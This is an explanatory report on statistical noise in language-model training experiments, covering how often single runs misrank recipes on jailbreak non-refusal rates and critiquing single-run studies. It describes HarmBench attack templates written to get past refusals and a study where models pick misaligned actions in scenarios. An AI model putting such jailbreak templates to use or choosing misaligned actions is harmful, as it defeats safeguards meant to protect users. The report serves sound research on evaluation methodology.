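A lab that trains one model with each of two recipes and compares how often the models answer jailbreak prompts will rank the recipes in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Chang and colleagues measured this with 150 assistants, six for each of 25 recipes. For every pair of recipes, they compared each assistant from one with each assistant from the other and checked whether the order of the two non-refusal rates matched the order of the two six-assistant averages. They found the reverse order in 23.4% of the 10,800 comparisons, and guessing would have reversed 50%.

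### Deriving the reversal rate

The rate at which single runs rank two recipes in the wrong order can be predicted from τ, the standard deviation of the recipes' true averages, and σ, the run-to-run standard deviation. For two recipes picked at random, the true gap between their averages, D, has a standard deviation of τ√2, and the noise in the measured gap, E, has a standard deviation of σ√2. The lab observes D + E, so it gets the order wrong when D + E and D have opposite signs.

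Now divide each quantity by its own standard deviation, so that x = D/(τ√2) and y = E/(σ√2). If both follow bell curves, the possible points (x, y) form a round cloud in which every direction from the centre is equally likely. The order is wrong when x is positive and y lies below −(τ/σ)x, and also in the mirror image of that region. Each region is a wedge with an angle of arctan(σ/τ), and the full circle is 2π, so

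reversal rate = 2 × arctan(σ/τ) / 2π = arctan(σ/τ) / π

If results vary as much between runs of the same recipe as between recipes, a comparison using one run of each recipe favors the wrong one 25% of the time. For the non-refusal rate, the standard deviation is 3.44 points between runs and 3.5 points between recipes, which gives an error rate of 24.7%. Averaging over three base models per recipe lowers the standard deviation between runs to 1.99 points and the error rate to 16.5%. With ten base models per recipe, the error rate is still 9.6%.

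The close match with the measured 23.4% is partly luck, because two departures from the formula roughly cancel. First, the measured rate uses six-assistant averages as the reference, and each average includes the assistant being tested, which makes agreement more likely. Allowing for that lowers the prediction to about 20%. Second, the recipe averages don't follow a bell curve. The heavily filtered recipe is so far above the others that hardly any single run would misrank it, and without it τ is only about 2.1. Treating that recipe separately raises the prediction to about 24%.

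The other 24 recipes are more typical of what labs compare. For two of them, the formula gives a 33% chance that the recipe with the worse true average scores better when each is run once, and a 24% chance when each is run three times.

Most reversals involve recipes that are nearly equal. When τ is 3.5, the average true gap in a reversed pair is 2.3 points, compared with about 4 points over all pairs. A lab that only wants a good recipe therefore loses little by picking the wrong one, but if it claims that its change makes models safer, a wrong sign makes that claim false. The next table gives the chance of a wrong order for a known true gap δ, which is the probability that a normal variable falls more than δ/(σ√2) standard deviations below its mean.

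| True gap in non-refusal rate | One run per recipe | Three runs per recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 42% | 36% |
| 3 points | 27% | 14% |
| 5 points | 15% | 4% |
| 10 points | 2% | Below 0.1% |

### Which attack works best

One checkpoint is also a poor guide to which attack is strongest, which red teams often want to know. The HarmBench prompts in the jailbreak set combine harmful requests with 91 attack templates, reusable wordings meant to get past a refusal. Chang and colleagues ranked the templates by their average non-refusal rate on each model. The top template was the same in 67% of pairs of assistants built on the same base model (95% interval 55% to 79%), compared with 27% of pairs from different runs of one recipe (19% to 35%).

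Ranking first is a strict test, because several templates may be almost tied. The team therefore also compared templates in pairs to see whether the one that led on one model also led on another. Leads of 10 to 20 points reversed in 2.2% of cases when the second assistant had the same base model, 25.3% when it came from another run of the same recipe, and 26.6% when it came from a different recipe. Even leads above 20 points reversed in 8.9% of cases on another run of the recipe, compared with 0.05% on the same base model. The team chose these size groups after seeing the data, but differences this large don't depend on the exact boundaries.

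Each template's score comes from only 5 to 24 prompts, so differences between runs on individual prompts have little chance to average out. Larger groups of prompts are more stable. The team took the 322 prompts (the top tenth) that broke one model most often and measured how often they broke another. The second model failed on them 0.994 times as often as the first if it shared the base model, 0.931 times if it shared only the recipe, and 0.919 times if it shared neither. Strong attacks found on one run mostly still work on the next, though their ranking may change.

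### Why reported effects are too large

In that last measurement, the team chose the prompts using half of the first model's answers and scored the model on the other half. If it had used the same answers for both, some prompts would have been chosen because of lucky answers, and the first model's score on them would have been too high. A lab makes the same kind of selection when it reports only the results that look large enough to matter. This produces the errors of size (Type M) and sign (Type S) described earlier, whose names come from a 2014 paper by Gelman and Carlin.

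Card and colleagues illustrate the exaggeration with a survey comparing two dialogue systems, where 65% of all people prefer system B. A survey of 100 people will detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 will detect it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose B, so every survey of that size that detects the preference overstates the true 65%.

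The sample size in a pretraining experiment is the number of training runs. Suppose a change to the data truly lowers the non-refusal rate by 3 points, and the lab knows that σ is 3.44. The table shows what the lab would find.

| Runs per arm | Chance of detecting the effect | Average size of the significant effects | Significant effects with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 11.8 points | 5% |
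| 3 | 19% | 7.0 points | 0.7% |
| 22 | 82% | 3.3 points | Almost none |

With one run per arm, a gap must exceed 9.5 points to be significant, so a reader who sees only significant results will think the effect is about four times as large as it is.

Measured gaps can be exaggerated even without a significance test. If a lab trains one model with each of ten equally good recipes and reports the best, that recipe will on average appear 5.3 points better than the typical one. Even without selection, the measured gap between two single runs is too large on average. The best estimate of the true gap is the measured gap multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). This multiplier is about a half for all 25 recipes and about a quarter for the 24 ordinary ones. With three runs per recipe, it rises to about three quarters for all 25.

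Card and colleagues also estimated how common low power was. They collected claimed improvements on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, most of them reported without a significance test. By their estimate, only 46% of the experiments would be expected to have adequate power, and about 51% of the results would have been significant. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, papers that claimed a new record improved on their baselines by 0.63 points on average, but an experiment could reliably detect only improvements of about 1.62 points or more. These estimates count only noise from the choice of test questions, so including variation between training runs would lower the estimated power further. They measure how weak the experiments were, not how many of the claims were false.

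### Four models and three gaps

The invented lab from the start of this report has a real counterpart. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems in the training data makes a model behave better or worse. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents, a stage they call midtraining. The baseline model used this text unchanged. For a second model, they filtered out discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

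The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, but not those in the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. On the article questions, the baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time.

Each of these figures comes from one run per condition. To judge the gaps, the next table uses the σ of 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues measured for 1B assistants refusing jailbreak prompts. The models here are 6.9B base models choosing between two actions, so their σ may be much higher or lower. The last column, which doesn't depend on that value, gives the σ above which a gap of that size between two single runs would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

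| Change to the training data | Misaligned choices | Gap from the baseline | Gap in standard deviations, if σ = 3.44 | Largest σ at which the gap is significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | +6 points | 1.2 | 2.2 points |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | −14 points | 2.9 | 5.1 points |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | −36 points | 7.4 | 13.0 points |

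Run-to-run variation is very unlikely to explain the 36-point gap. σ would have to be about 13 points, which would put about a third of baseline runs below 32% or above 58%. The largest σ measured for refusals, on harmless prompts, is 4.5 points. The 14-point gap would also be significant with a σ of 4.5 points, but only just. The smallest gap, 6 points, could easily be chance, because two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least that much about 22% of the time with the borrowed σ.

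Other results in the study also leave the 6-point effect in doubt. On the textbook questions, the model trained on misaligned examples and the baseline both scored 40%. After identical post-training, the order reversed, with the model trained on misaligned examples scoring lower than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away later. That may be right, but a difference due to chance could also shrink or change sign from one test to another. With one run per condition, it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right. The same model also became more aligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though it was still being trained on misaligned examples, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for that.

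The error bars show the standard error over eight versions of each prompt, made from four wordings and two answer orders, and are one or two points for the models discussed here. They describe how much one trained model's score would change with other prompt formats, not with another training run. The textbook questions test whether a result extends to new questions, but the same four models answered them, so they don't measure variation between training runs either.

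### Variants as partial replications

Tice and colleagues trained more models than these four, and some of them serve as partial replications. One model, trained on filtered text with the documents about aligned AIs added throughout, chose the misaligned action 4% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text alone. The effect of the aligned documents therefore appears in two comparisons that share no runs, 45% to 9% and 31% to 4%, which is good evidence that it isn't the result of one lucky run. Both comparisons use the same synthetic documents and the same test, so they can't show whether different documents would work as well.

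Other variants received the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or in a further billion tokens of training after it. On filtered text, those with aligned documents scored 2.3% and 2.8%. All these variants share their pretraining with a baseline, as in the paired designs described earlier, so they show clearly that the documents change a given checkpoint, but not how much separately pretrained models differ. Variants that received the misaligned documents late also moved further from the baseline, in the expected direction, than the model that trained on them throughout. This is better evidence than the 6-point gap that misaligned examples can worsen a base model.

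Rankings among the variants are less certain. After post-training, the model trained on aligned documents throughout scored 13.2%, and the one that received them only at the very end scored 15.2%. The paper describes the first as the best but concludes only that late training remains effective, which is a safer conclusion to draw from a 2-point gap.

### The defence of one run per condition

Each full run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so two more runs of each of the four main conditions would have added about 160,000. Tice and colleagues chose to use their compute for more kinds of data instead. They cite work, including PolyPythias, that found training dynamics to be surprisingly stable across seeds, and they point to their eight prompt formats and the scores they report for checkpoints during midtraining.

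Cost is a fair reason to train single models, but stability is a weaker one. The PolyPythias runs, all much smaller than these models, were stable on benchmark accuracy but varied widely on gender-bias tests, which are closer to a misalignment score. Checkpoints from a single midtraining run can't show how a new run would turn out.

The paper also considers seed variation as a possible explanation for a loss in capabilities. After post-training, the model that saw aligned documents throughout averaged 45% on seven benchmarks, against 49% for the baseline. The paper suggests that the new data order may have caused some of this loss, but the cost of pretraining prevented measurement of natural variation across seeds. If seeds did matter that much for capabilities, they could matter for alignment too, but chance is a poor explanation for the capability loss. The model lost 11 points on both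 ARC Easy and PIQA, while scores on a single benchmark usually vary by less than 2 points between base models trained with the same recipe. Post-training could add to that variation, but probably not enough to account for 11 points on both.

Tice and colleagues have released their models, training data and evaluations, so another group with enough compute could repeat any of the conditions.

### One main result and one mechanism, reseeded

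*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tests the effect of training on bracket sequences before ordinary text. It uses a single run for nearly every configuration, but repeats the most important one, a 3B model on a web-dominated mixture called Marin, with three seeds per arm. Each seed changed both the initialization and the data order. The table gives the change due to the bracket training. The retrieval loss measures how well a model reproduces a list of nouns from earlier in its context, and lower is better.

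| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks (points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| BLiMP grammar test (points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Retrieval loss (nats) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

The main gain held up very well with new seeds. It is about seven times the standard deviation across the baseline's three seeds, which is 0.25 points. The team had chosen this configuration partly because it showed the largest gain at 3B. A gain selected that way would normally shrink when repeated, but this one barely changed.

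On grammar, a single run could have supported either conclusion, because the baseline alone varied by 1.6 points between seeds, more than any of the three differences. Earlier work had explained the benefit of bracket training as a head start on grammar, and the unstable sign of the grammar effect is one of the paper's reasons for rejecting that explanation. The choice of checkpoint also matters. In six of the 12 combinations of model size and data mixture, the grammar effect at the final checkpoint had a different sign from its average over the last six checkpoints. This never happened for the average of ten benchmarks.

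The paper's preferred explanation for the gain is better retrieval from earlier text, but the results from its new seeds weaken this explanation somewhat. The two additional runs changed the retrieval loss by −0.013 on average, less than a fifth of the original −0.073, and in one of them the loss increased. The paper acknowledges this and relies instead on the other configurations. Retrieval improved in all 12 combinations, which would happen one time in 4,096 if the bracket training had no effect and the combinations were independent. So bracket training probably does improve retrieval, but the size of the effect in any one configuration is uncertain.

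### A project that measured its noise late

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, repeated runs only after drawing conclusions. They fine-tuned large open models to reason in Greek using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Accuracy on their Greek benchmark didn't improve, so they spent several weeks building five more training corpora. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed.

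The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, and their range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe previously measured between single runs. Five conclusions that had already been written down were withdrawn. The usual error bar for a test of 1,000 questions, about 3.4 points, covers only the choice of questions, so it did not reveal the variation between runs.

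Much of the difference came from missing final lines rather than reasoning ability. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, against 10% and 3% in the other two. The scores look more like two ordinary runs and one failure than a bell curve, and three runs are far too few to estimate how often such failures occur. Even assuming a bell curve, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is very wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. All three runs started from the same pretrained model, so none of this variation comes from pretraining.

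The paper applies this range, which it calls the noise floor, less strictly to its negative conclusions. A model trained on the 15,607 examples rated highest for good reasoning structure scored 69.5%, and one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 69.0%. The paper concludes that data selection does nothing, but the experiment leaves the question open. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points per run, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Even if selection truly helped by 5 points, the model trained on selected data would lead by half a point or less, or score lower, nearly a quarter of the time.

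One accuracy effect held up, and it came from 15 separately trained models rather than two. Six models trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6%, while nine that then received a second phase including ordinary conversations averaged 66.7% (permutation test, p = 0.0008). However, these were whatever runs the project had accumulated, and the corpus version varied within both groups. Comparing only models trained on the same version raised p to 0.125, but that test allowed just 16 rearrangements of the labels, so the lowest p it could have reached was 0.0625.

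Some measures varied little between the three seeds. In every run, the typical model answer contained reasoning entirely in Greek, and the median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. The models reasoned in Greek on none of 1,000 questions before fine-tuning and on about 98% afterwards. A single run would have been enough to establish that change, but not a change of several points in accuracy.

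Repeating runs also doesn't correct errors caused by the evaluation format, as the same project found. All 12 fine-tuned models scored lower than the original model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos took this as evidence that fine-tuning had erased some knowledge. When they asked the same questions but required only a letter as the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. The earlier loss had come from the answer format and would have appeared again with more seeds.
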